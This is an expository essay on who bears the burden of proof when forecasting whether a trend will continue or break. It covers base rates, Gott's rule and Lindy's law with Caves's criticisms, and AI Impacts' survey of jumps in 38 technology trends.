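# Who bears the burden of proof when forecasting that a trend will continue or break

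## What a burden of proof is in a dispute about a trend

A burden of proof is an obligation to give evidence or lose the argument. Criminal courts place it on the prosecutor, but forecasters have no judge to assign it. A trend is a regular pattern of change in a measured quantity. When two people disagree about whether one will continue, each tends to treat their own forecast as the default and wait for the other to argue against it. Economists have had this dispute over productivity, energy analysts over solar power, engineers over computer chips and, more recently, many people over artificial intelligence.

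Suppose a city's water use has risen by about 3% a year for twenty years, from 100 million litres a day to about 181 million. The water company's engineer expects the rise to continue and wants a second reservoir. The accountant expects it to stop. The engineer points to the twenty years of figures and asks why next year should be different. The accountant replies that no city can use 3% more water every year forever, and asks what will keep the rise going.

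Both requests sound fair, and the two of them could keep repeating them, because "the burden is on you" can mean several things. It can mean that, before anyone looks closely at this city, a break should be considered unlikely. It can mean that the other person should speak next and give reasons. Or it can be about how much evidence the company should want before it spends money. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

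### The starting probability

Before looking at the details of a case, forecasters usually estimate a probability from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. Suppose 200 other cities had twenty-year rises in water use, and in 10 of them the rise ended the following year. The base rate for the rise ending is 5%, so the default forecast is a 95% probability that growth continues next year. The default is the forecast to hold until someone brings evidence about this particular city.

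A 5% probability that growth will halt is odds of 1 to 19. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies those odds by how much more probable the evidence is if a halt is coming than if it isn't. To make a halt as likely as not, the accountant needs evidence that is 19 times more probable if growth is about to stop than if it isn't. A new legal cap on how much water the city may take from its river might be strong enough evidence, but one month of weak sales is not, because weak months also occur in many years when growth continues.

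But the accountant can also dispute the 5%. Suppose 20 of those 200 cities had just put a meter in every home, as this one has, and growth ended in 6 of the 20. The base rate for those cities is 30%, so evidence a little over twice as probable under a halt as under continued growth is enough to reach even odds. Both base rates are correct. The narrower class resembles this city more closely but contains far fewer cases, and someone who has already picked a side can usually find a class that supports it. Many apparent disputes over who must prove what are about which past cases to count.

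The accountant's side also has a well-known default, which the economist Herbert Stein (1997) stated as Stein's Law: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." It came out of a discussion of the balance-of-payments deficit in the 1980s, and Stein aimed it at people who thought that somebody had to step in and stop such things, perhaps at once. The law is true, but it gives no date, so a rise that must end within 500 years may still be very likely to continue next year.

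### The duty to give reasons

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, the philosophers Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) distinguish two duties that are both called the "burden of proof". The attitudinal burden is the duty to have enough evidence for what you think, and the dialectical burden is the duty to produce that evidence in a discussion. They compare the evidence to a visa, which a foreigner needs the whole time but has to show only at the airport.

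Aijaz and colleagues argue that when people want only the truth, the duty to have evidence always falls equally on both sides. Anything that raises the probability that growth continues lowers the probability that it doesn't by the same amount, so neither side can be held to a stricter standard. This is consistent with a lopsided base rate, because the 95% is itself evidence, which the engineer needs and already has.

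The duty to speak up, by contrast, can be very uneven even among people who only want the truth, because time is short and nobody can reopen every question. Someone who announces cold fusion has to argue for it, while someone who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't. Taxpayers have to document their income because they have the records. In another of the paper's examples, a traveller who is late for an appointment reaches a fork in the road. At first nobody owes more of an argument for left than for right, but once good evidence points left, a companion who still favours right owes an explanation. According to the paper, a slight edge for one side probably wouldn't be enough to shift the duty.

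The engineer's long record makes it reasonable to ask the accountant to go next. If the accountant then produces the river cap, it is the engineer's turn. None of this changes the probabilities by itself, because the city's future water use doesn't depend on whether the accountant replies. Richard Whately made a similar distinction in his 1828 book on rhetoric, which Aijaz and colleagues quote. He called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground" and distinguished it from a "preponderance of probability".

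### Four kinds of break

A trend break is a lasting departure from a trend, and it comes in at least four kinds.

- In a jump, the level moves all at once and the old growth rate may then resume. The city takes over a neighbouring town's pipes, water use goes up 15% in a month, and after that it grows at 3% as before.
- In a speed-up, the rate rises, say from 3% a year to 5%.
- In a slowdown, the rate falls but stays above zero.
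- In a halt, growth stops. (A quantity that goes on to fall has halted first.)

Evidence about one kind of break is usually weak evidence about another. Merger talks with the neighbouring town make a jump more likely but do not affect how much water the river holds. A study which found that trends rarely jump would not show that they rarely break, because they might still often slow down. Some kinds of break also make others more likely. If the river can supply at most 300 million litres a day, growth of 3% reaches that limit in about seventeen years and growth of 5% in about ten, so a speed-up makes the halt come sooner.

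The same goes for a forecaster's track record. The 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* forecast decades of growth and then a collapse. Researchers at the University of Melbourne found that the world had followed the book's curves for forty years, and *The Guardian* reported this as a sign that collapse was near. In *The Guardian vs. Induction* (2014), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected that those forty years had tested only the forecast that existing trends would continue. That part is easy to predict, so getting it right is little evidence that a forecaster can predict the reversal. Alexander also sketched two other curves, one levelling off gently and one rising forever, and by eye they fitted the record about as well.

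A reader replied in the comments that the turn was not arbitrary, because the book had given reasons for it, and that the lack of a collapse so far didn't count against the forecast. That seems right. Another reader more usefully suggested examining the reasons. If a book predicts that birth rates will change from 2020, some age groups or regions ought to show the change earlier. This kind of check can distinguish the collapse forecast from its rivals before the date arrives, which forty years of matching curves could not do.

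### How far ahead

Whether a trend is more likely to continue than to break depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance that a trend that has lasted until now ends in the next unit of time, is a constant 5% a year. The chance that the trend is still unbroken after *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% after one year, 60% after ten, 51% after thirteen and 49% after fourteen.

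| Chance of a break each year | Unbroken after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The engineer and the accountant could agree on every number in the middle row and still disagree if the engineer were thinking about next year's budget and the accountant about the twenty years it will take to pay off a reservoir. Asking what period each forecast covers would settle the dispute faster than arguing about who bears the burden of proof.

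The arithmetic assumes a constant hazard, which is often a poor assumption. Lindy's law, the claim that the longer something has lasted the longer we should expect it to last, implies a hazard that falls with age, while a ceiling like the river's implies one that rises as the trend approaches it. The 5% also covers breaks of every kind. After fourteen years the chance of an unbroken trend is below half, but the other 51% is spread over jumps, speed-ups, slowdowns and halts, so continuation may well still be the most likely single outcome. Someone who calls continuation the default could mean that it is more probable than all the alternatives together, or only that it is more probable than any one of them, which at long horizons can be true even when the stronger claim is false.

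### The evidence needed before acting

Aijaz and colleagues illustrate the third burden with a man who comes to clean his sibling's gutters and finds his own ladder too short. He shouldn't climb the longer one in the house unless he has good evidence that it is safe. He can have no view on its safety, or even think it is probably fine, and still stay on the ground, because clean gutters are worth much less to him than his life.

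To state the rule generally, let *p* be the probability of an outcome, *c* the cost of preparing for it needlessly, and *L* the loss that preparing would avert, net of the cost of preparing. Preparing gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth doing when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

Suppose the water company can pay 1 million for a clause that lets it cancel the reservoir contract, and that the clause saves it a net 19 million if growth halts. The threshold probability of a halt above which the clause is worth buying is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the yearly chance of a halt is 5%, a one-year clause just breaks even. A clause that lasts the ten years of construction covers a 40% chance of a halt, eight times the threshold. The engineer should buy that clause even while believing that growth will probably continue.

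Weather forecasters use the same rule but define the terms slightly differently. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson define the cost as what a user pays for precautions whether or not the bad weather comes, and the loss as the full damage if no precautions are taken. If the cost is a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. The net saving is the loss minus the cost, or nine times the cost, so the formula above gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + 9).

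The threshold can also be high. If preparing costs 19 and averts a net loss of 1, the probability of trouble has to exceed 95% to justify preparing. Big stakes don't automatically favour whoever is predicting trouble, because the cost of preparing matters as much as the loss it might prevent. This applies both to reservoirs and to arguments from the stakes of AI.

People apply thresholds of proof where they don't belong. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that the law has to reach practical decisions, whereas the aim of a critical discussion is often just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief. A jury must convict or acquit, but a forecaster can just say 30%. The accountant would therefore be wrong to demand that the engineer prove continued growth beyond reasonable doubt. It would be equally wrong to argue that we should expect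 a halt because it is worth insuring against.

### What counts as the same trend

The engineer assumes that the past is a guide to the future. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no reasoning supports this assumption, and that past regularity alone does not prove that things will stay regular. Bread has always nourished us, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's loaf won't, so logic alone cannot rule it out. Experience can't rule it out either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume also assigned a burden of proof, saying that anyone who claims there is an argument linking past to future has to produce it.

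Hume's doubt applies equally to forecasts that a trend will continue and forecasts that it will break, so it doesn't help the accountant. If the past is no guide, the accountant can't rely on the record of the metered cities either, and has no reason to think that rivers run low when people take too much from them. Hume never meant his doubt as advice on what to do, and wrote that "as an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point."

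Two centuries later, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a complaint that matters more for forecasters in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), which grew out of lectures he gave in 1953. He argued that it is no use saying that good predictions follow past regularities without saying which ones, because "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." As an example, he called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before *t*, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first regularity leads us to expect that the next emerald, if first examined after *t*, will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

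"Growing at 3% a year" and "growing at 3% a year until next January, then flat" fit the record of water use to date equally well, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far. The date in the second description doesn't show that it is contrived, because someone brought up on "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman held that valid predictions are the ones that fit how people have actually described and anticipated the world. Alexander, who used a looser version of grue in which the emeralds themselves change colour, preferred to say that green is simpler. Both views favour the engineer's forecast of continued growth, so an accountant who forecasts a halt in January needs to give a reason for that date.

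Cases are harder when both descriptions are ordinary. A rise in use from 100 million litres a day to 181 million over twenty years fits growth of 3% a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. It also roughly fits an extra 4 million litres a day each year, which is a straight line in levels. Halfway through the twenty years the two lines are only about 4% apart, a difference that a few wet summers could hide. Twenty years further on, constant percentage growth gives 326 million litres a day and the constant increase gives 261 million. If use keeps rising by 4 million a year, its growth rate falls from 2.2% a year to 1.5% over that second period. An engineer who plots logarithms would then report a slowdown, while one who plots levels would see the trend continuing.

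Economists have a dispute of this form about total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. Growth theory normally assumes that it grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grows in a straight line across countries and periods, and concluded that American productivity growth has been stable. On the exponential assumption, the same line would show a steady slowdown. For the United States, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that their estimates favour the additive model over the exponential one even when they initially give it a low probability. Anyone who accepts that result has to treat the claim that American productivity is still growing at its old percentage rate as the surprising one.

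Not everyone accepts it. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays a critique of the 2022 paper. According to the critique, exponentials do better over longer periods once the comparison is fair, and the straight line's success on recent data has more to do with how the models treat errors than with growth itself. The critique predates the 2026 estimates, so it does not answer them. But by Philippon's own account the length of the record matters, because over the distant past the additive model needs several straight lines joined end to end, with the size of the yearly step changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

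## Predicting how long something will last from its age: Gott's rule and Lindy's law

The base rate in the water example came from the records of 200 other cities. Often nobody has such records, and a forecaster knows little about a trend except how long it has lasted. Lindy's law and a formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott both make a forecast from the trend's age alone. If either worked for everything, it would settle who has the default, because anyone could calculate from a trend's age how likely it is to last.

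Lindy's law is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians met to talk about their business. In Albert Goldman's 1964 article "Lindy's Law", a comedian has a fixed stock of material, so one who is on television every week burns out quickly, while one who keeps to guest spots can last into old age. The usual account is closer to the opposite. In it, the comedians reckoned that a show that had run for two weeks would run for two more, and that one that had run for two years would run for another two.

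In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name Lindy for the rule that however much work a person has produced so far, they will on average produce as much again. Nassim Taleb extended the rule in his 2012 book *Antifragile* to anything without a natural limit on its life. A book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty, and if it is still in print ten years later, it can then expect another fifty. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord traces this history and says it is unclear whether Goldman and Mandelbrot meant the same principle.

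Gott had a similar idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. That half begins when a quarter of the Wall's life is over and its future is three times as long as its past, and ends when three quarters are over and its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

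Gott (1993) published the method in *Nature*, in a paper titled *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He named it after the Copernican principle, the idea that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special place. *Nature* was then 123 years old, and Gott gave it a 95% chance of publishing for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. On the day the paper came out, he also looked up the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway and telephoned the theatres to ask how long each had been running.

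### Deriving Gott's rule

Let *t* be the present age of something and *T* its total duration. If the moment of looking isn't special, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is at most *x* is simply *x*. For the thing to last at least *Y* times its present age again, *T* has to be at least (1 + *Y*)*t*, which means that *t*/*T* has to be at most 1/(1 + *Y*). Therefore:

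chance of lasting at least *Y* times the present age again = 1/(1 + *Y*)

The chance of lasting at least as long again is 1/2, and the chance of lasting at least nine times as long again is 1/10. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5%, or 1/40, at each end. The chance that the remaining life is at least 1/39 of the present age is 1/(1 + 1/39), or 39/40, and the chance that it is at least 39 times the present age is 1/40. The difference is 38/40, so there is a 95% chance that the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age.

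For a trend that is *t* years old, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*t* + 1) that it ends within a year. The city's twenty-year rise in water use has a 1 in 21 chance of ending next year, or 4.8%, very close to the 5% from the 200 other cities. A one-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within a year. The rule therefore gives the engineer a strong default for next year's budget, but it gives neither side a default over twenty years, because the chance that the rise ends in that time is 50%.

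### Which lifetimes follow Lindy's law

Gott's rule is a special case of a wider pattern. Lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with exponent *a* if something that has reached age *t* survives a further time *s* with probability

(*t*/(*t* + *s*))ᵃ

The hazard rate is then *a*/*t*, so it halves whenever the age doubles. Setting *a* = 1 gives Gott's rule, under which the survival probability reaches a half when *s* = *t*, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean remaining life is infinite, because a few very long survivals dominate the average. With *a* = 2, the mean remaining life equals the present age, but the median is (√2 − 1)*t*, or about 41% of the present age.

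Mandelbrot and Taleb stated the law in terms of averages, which requires *a* = 2. Gott's rule makes the median equal to the age, which requires *a* = 1. As Ord points out, both can't be true of the same thing, so anyone who invokes an exact Lindy's law has to choose. For a trend that has lasted twenty years, the choice matters a good deal:

| Forecast for a 20-year-old trend | Lasts 1 more year | 5 more | 10 more | 20 more | 100 more |
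|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median version (*a* = 1, Gott's rule) | 95% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Mean version (*a* = 2) | 91% | 64% | 44% | 25% | 3% |
| Constant 5% hazard | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |

The accountant could accept Lindy's law in Mandelbrot's version and still bet against the rise lasting ten more years.

The mean and median versions of the law can differ far more than this. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) applied the law to signals from alien technology, assuming that new signals appear at a steady rate and last between one year and a billion years. Under the mean version, a signal we detect has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. Under the median version, their formula raises that limit to about 350 million years.

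### A constant but unknown hazard

Ord shows that things which follow Lindy's law needn't get tougher, or change at all, as they get older, even though the hazard in a Pareto distribution falls with age. Taleb, by contrast, describes them as ageing in reverse.

If a trend's yearly chance of ending is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the chance that it ends within the first year is 10.5%. The trend has a 90% chance of lasting ten years if the true rate is 1%, and an 11% chance if it is 20%. So once it has lasted ten years, the odds are more than eight to one that the rate is 1%, and the chance that it ends in the next year falls to 3.0%. The true rate is the same as it was at the start, which is why Ord says the change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed."

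Ord's calculation treats every value of the unknown rate between zero and some maximum *K* as equally likely. Averaging over those rates gives the chance of surviving to age *t* as (1 − e⁻ᴷᵗ)/(*Kt*). As *t* grows, this approaches 1/(*Kt*), which falls in inverse proportion to age, as Gott's rule requires.

A gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, gives a neater formula. Let the prior density of the rate *k* be proportional to kᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇᵏ. Averaging the survival chance e⁻ᵏᵗ over this prior gives (*b*/(*b* + *t*))ᵃ. Dividing the chance of reaching age *t* + *s* by the chance of reaching age *t* then gives the chance that something of age *t* survives a further *s*:

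((*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*))ᵃ

This is the Pareto formula with *b* added to the age, as if the thing had already survived *b* extra years. The effect of *b* shrinks as the actual age grows. When *a* = 1 and *b* is small, the result is very close to Gott's rule.

The effect lasts indefinitely only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two rates, the yearly chance of ending can never fall below 1%, so after a few decades further survival barely changes the forecast. Ord also finds that the effect can persist even if the hazard rises with age, provided it rises no faster than a power of age. Human mortality rises exponentially in later life, so the effect disappears at those ages.

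This is a reasonable argument for the engineer. Twenty years of growth are evidence that the trend is a durable kind, even if nothing about the city makes growth more secure each year. But the argument depends on not already knowing how likely such trends are to end in any given year. For example, someone who has studied human life tables learns almost nothing about mortality from one more person reaching 60.

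### Caves's objection

The derivation of Gott's rule is the same for a wall, a journal or a dog. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000) thought that a rule that ignored everything we know about a thing except its age had to be wrong, and he looked for the mistake in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

Caves accepts part of the argument. If you come across something in progress and don't know its age, you are as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. But once you know the age, you have to ask how long things of that age go on to last. Let Π(*t*) be the probability, judged beforehand, that such a thing lasts at least *t*. Learning that it has reached age *t* rules out all shorter durations and does nothing else, so the chance that it lasts at least *Y* times as long again is

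Π((1 + *Y*)*t*)/Π(*t*)

The probability that something will last at least *Y* times its current age into the future depends wholly on the prior over total durations. It equals 1/(1 + *Y*) at every age only if Π(*t*), the prior probability of lasting longer than *t*, is proportional to 1/*t*, which means a prior density proportional to 1/*T*². That prior has the same shape whether we measure time in minutes or centuries. According to Caves, it is reasonable only for someone who can't identify any time scale in the problem.

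His examples all have an obvious time scale. Suppose kidnappers start a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and you wake to find that it has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives you an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, though you know you have ten. The rule would also give a stranger celebrating a 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

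Gott had already given his rule a Bayesian derivation in reply to another critic. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/*T*, a standard choice for an unknown positive quantity, and multiplies it by another 1/*T* because a long-lived thing spends a smaller share of its life near any particular age. Gott's rule follows from the product, 1/*T*². Caves objects that the derivation omits a factor of *T*, which cancels the extra 1/*T*, because a visitor who arrives at a random time is more likely to find a long-lived thing still going.

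Gott (2007) replies in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the correction makes no difference to someone who doesn't know the time scale. If the durations have an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, weighting them by *T* and then averaging over a vague prior for the rate gives 1/*T* again. On this view, the rule requires only that the forecaster not know the time scale, though one may well exist. This is close to Ord's argument and seems a better defence than the appeal to not being special, but it doesn't help anyone who knows something about the scale.

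Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, illustrates this with baseball. In 1996 the science writer James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott gave a 95% chance that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077 (Glanz, 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). They won in 2005. By Gott's rule, the chance that a 79-year wait would end within nine years was 1 − 79/88, or 10%. Caves compares this with the chance if each of thirty clubs were equally likely to win every year, which is 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 26%.

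The win was 2.6 times more probable if the teams had equal chances than under Gott's rule, so it is only mild evidence against the rule. Caves's better argument is that players retire and teams change owners in far less than 79 years, so a club's long run of failure shouldn't count for much once the people responsible have gone.

Knowing the time scale can change a forecast a great deal. Gott's rule gives the journal *Nature* a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves tried a constant death rate of one in sixty per year, reasoning that an established journal faces its next test over roughly a human lifetime, and got 13%. When he let the death rate fall with age but kept the sixty-year scale, he got about 30%. He insisted only on including some time scale, not on any of these figures.

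### Whether Gott's successes are evidence

Gott's intervals have a good record. By 2007, according to Gott, 40 of the 44 plays and musicals had closed, all within their limits. *Cats*, for example, had run for 3,885 days when he made the forecast and ran for another 2,663. He also checked the 313 heads of state and government who were in power when his paper came out. Assuming that none of those still in office stays past the age of 100, the forecasts were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still undecided.

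However, almost any random collection would do about as well. If we catch things at random moments in their lives, about 95% will be in the middle 95% of their lives, however their lifetimes are distributed. Gott's calculation from actuarial tables gives a success rate of 96% for human lifespans, although people don't become less likely to die as they age. Ord imagines estimating, in every year of each person's life, that their remaining life will equal their present age. Half of the estimates would be too low and half too high, but they would be badly wrong for children and the very old. A good score across all ages therefore doesn't show that the rule works at any particular age.

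Caves proposed to test Gott's rule on the 24 dogs owned by members of his department, six of which were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't reach twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He also objected that his formula applied to a dog picked at random, not to the oldest ones. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

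Gott was right that his guarantee covers only dogs chosen at random. But this greatly limits its use, because forecasters nearly always know the age of the thing they are asking about. The water company wants to know about a rise in water use that has lasted twenty years, and the rule can do well on average over rises of all ages without being reliable for rises of that age.

### What the defenders keep

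The philosopher Bradley Monton and Sherri Roush argued in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001) that Gott's reasoning refuted itself, but by 2005 Monton had decided that it was mostly right. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland ask us to imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. A clock beside one shows that it has been erupting for some minutes, and a clock beside the other shows years. The visitor would be much more surprised if the one that had been erupting for years stopped at that moment.

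Monton and Kierland say that Caves misread Gott, who never meant the rule to override real information about how long such things last. The philosopher Elliott Sober held that even the assumption that we observe something at a random moment in its life needs evidence, and that a forecaster without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that the data may be hard to get, and that a forecaster can reasonably use the rule in the meantime.

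They also defend a weaker claim, that in many cases greater age makes a longer future more likely, even where Gott's exact numbers are wrong. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks, although nobody should use 1/(1 + *Y*) to work out how much longer. In a dispute about a trend, this claim is more useful than the formula because it supports giving a long record some weight without specifying how much.

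The two sides differ less than their tone suggests. Caves writes that Gott's rule is the best bet for someone who can't identify any time scale. But he thinks people can usually identify one for human institutions, and Gott applied the rule to many of them.

### Which kinds of thing show the effect

Whether older things of some kind last longer has to be tested with data. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes one test, which is to plot the share of a population that survives to each age. If the points form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the hazard is constant and age is irrelevant. If they form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, the lifetimes follow a power law and survival chances improve with age.

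The hazard falls with age for some things and stays constant for others. It falls for noodles, juice and sandwiches in a Japanese convenience store chain, according to data reviewed in *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015). Comic series in Japanese weekly magazines show an even stronger tendency for a few to last extremely long. Japanese firms that went bankrupt in 1997 fit a constant hazard, and Gott gives the same pattern for mammal species, which last two million years on average.

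*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports a falling hazard in all six groups of Wikipedia content it examined. The effect was strongest in the most volatile group, perhaps because editors had repeatedly checked whatever survived there.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, worked out the best forecast for several everyday quantities. Films' box-office takings roughly follow a power law, and the best guess for a film's total is about 1.5 times what it has taken so far. Human lifespans are roughly bell-shaped, so the best guess for the lifespan of a man aged 18 or 39 is about 75 years. For members of the US House of Representatives, the best guess for the total term is the time already served plus a constant, so someone with fifteen years' service should expect to serve only as many more years as a newcomer. The pattern is different for national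 leaders. A study of 2,256 of them by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which Gott quotes, found that time in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would last.

Pooling can also create the effect. In Ord's example, a mixture of radioactive isotopes, the atoms that have lasted longest are likely to last longest from now on, because the less stable isotopes have mostly decayed. Among atoms of a single isotope, age is irrelevant. Someone who pooled trends in water use, film attendance and crop yields might likewise find that old trends outlast young ones, even if age made no difference among water trends alone.

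### When the thing that lasts is a trend

Anyone who applies Lindy's law to a trend, as people did in a 2026 argument about AI progress, has to choose when the trend started and a rule for when it has ended. A play doesn't require these choices because it has an opening night and a closing night.

Gott made a forecast of nearly this kind in October 1999, when a reporter asked him how long it would be until the next record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index. The start date was clear, because the last record, a fall of 554 points, had come 723 days earlier. The end was also clearly defined, as either a bigger fall or the end of the index itself. Gott gave a 95% chance that the wait would end between 7 November 1999 and the end of 2076, and on 14 April 2000 the index fell by 617 points. But he measured falls in points, and someone who used percentages could have had a different record,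 start date and forecast.

The water company has more freedom to choose when its trend began. Its figures go back twenty years, but water use may have been rising for sixty. Under Gott's rule, the rise has a 50% chance of lasting another twenty years if it is twenty years old, and a 75% chance if it is sixty. The accountant could argue that a new trend began last year, when the city fitted its meters, which would make the chance 5%. All three dates are defensible, and the choice between them changes the forecast more than the choice between the two versions of Lindy's law.

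The rule for deciding when the trend has ended matters just as much. If a single year of growth below 2% ends it, the rise has probably ended and restarted several times, and the current run is young. If it takes five years without growth to end it, the trend is much older, but a slowdown from 3% to 1% no longer counts as a break. The engineer has to use the same rule for the past and the future. An age calculated by ignoring weak years can't justify a forecast of steady 3% growth.

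Gott's formula assumes that people observe something at a random moment in its life. He wouldn't use it at a wedding, because the guests have come specifically to see the marriage begin. People usually start arguing about a trend when it has just become impressive or when the latest figure looks weak, so they aren't observing it at a random moment either.

The city has an identifiable time scale, because 3% growth will reach the river's limit in about seventeen years. Gott's rule gives the twenty-year-old rise a 54% chance of lasting longer than that. Unless the city finds another source of water, the engineer should ignore that estimate and plan for the river's limit.

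## How often technology records jump: a survey of 38 trends

The water company could look up what had happened in 200 other cities, which is better evidence than how long its own trend had lasted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, tried to build a similar list for technology. Between 2015 and 2020 its staff, led by Katja Grace, collected records such as the tallest building and the fastest Atlantic crossing, and counted how often a record had jumped far ahead of its past trend. They wanted a starting probability for the claim that AI would make a similar jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, reports the results.

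### How the researchers measured a jump

The group started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for steep graphs. Others came from readers, whom the group offered $50 to $500 per example, according to Discover. The researchers then looked for something measurable in each case, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

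AI Impacts describes how it set the past rate in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. At each new record, it judged whether progress so far looked more like a straight line or an exponential, then took the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. If two records in a row came in far ahead of the trend, it started a new, faster trend at the third.

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and five of those years have really passed, so the jump (AI Impacts calls it a discontinuity) is 95 years. For a straight-line trend:

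jump in years = (new record − last record)/(past gain per year) − years since the last record

For an exponential trend, the same comparison uses logarithms. If the 600 units had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at that level, the machine would be about 81 years early.

AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and "moderate" if it was worth 10 to 100. But many old records are so sparse or erratic that a new point can land a century ahead of the best-guess line without being very surprising. Beauvais Cathedral, for example, scored 138 years in 1569 as the tallest freestanding structure then standing, although people had built taller ones before. So AI Impacts also labeled jumps "robust" if it judged them clear departures from a well-established trend, and Beauvais did not qualify.

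### What they found

| | All jumps of 10+ years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event could break several records. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor found in 1987.

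Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

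The 1858 telegraph cable sped up the delivery of a 140-character message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of earlier progress. Ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 it rose from 35 to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate that would have taken 141 years, so the record jumped 140 years ahead of the trend.

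Some famous advances were not jumps. In 2010 and 2011, every team in the ImageNet competition mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend covered only two years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a rating four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out.

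### The same jumps as a yearly chance and as a share of progress

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump within ten years, so someone who forecasts one this decade bears a heavy burden of proof.

But Grace also points out that large, robust jumps account for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. Roughly 14% is therefore the better starting estimate for whether a technology will reach some distant level by a jump rather than by steady steps, while 0.1% is the starting estimate for a jump next year. Two people arguing about "sudden progress" could both quote the survey correctly and give figures that differ by more than a factor of 100.

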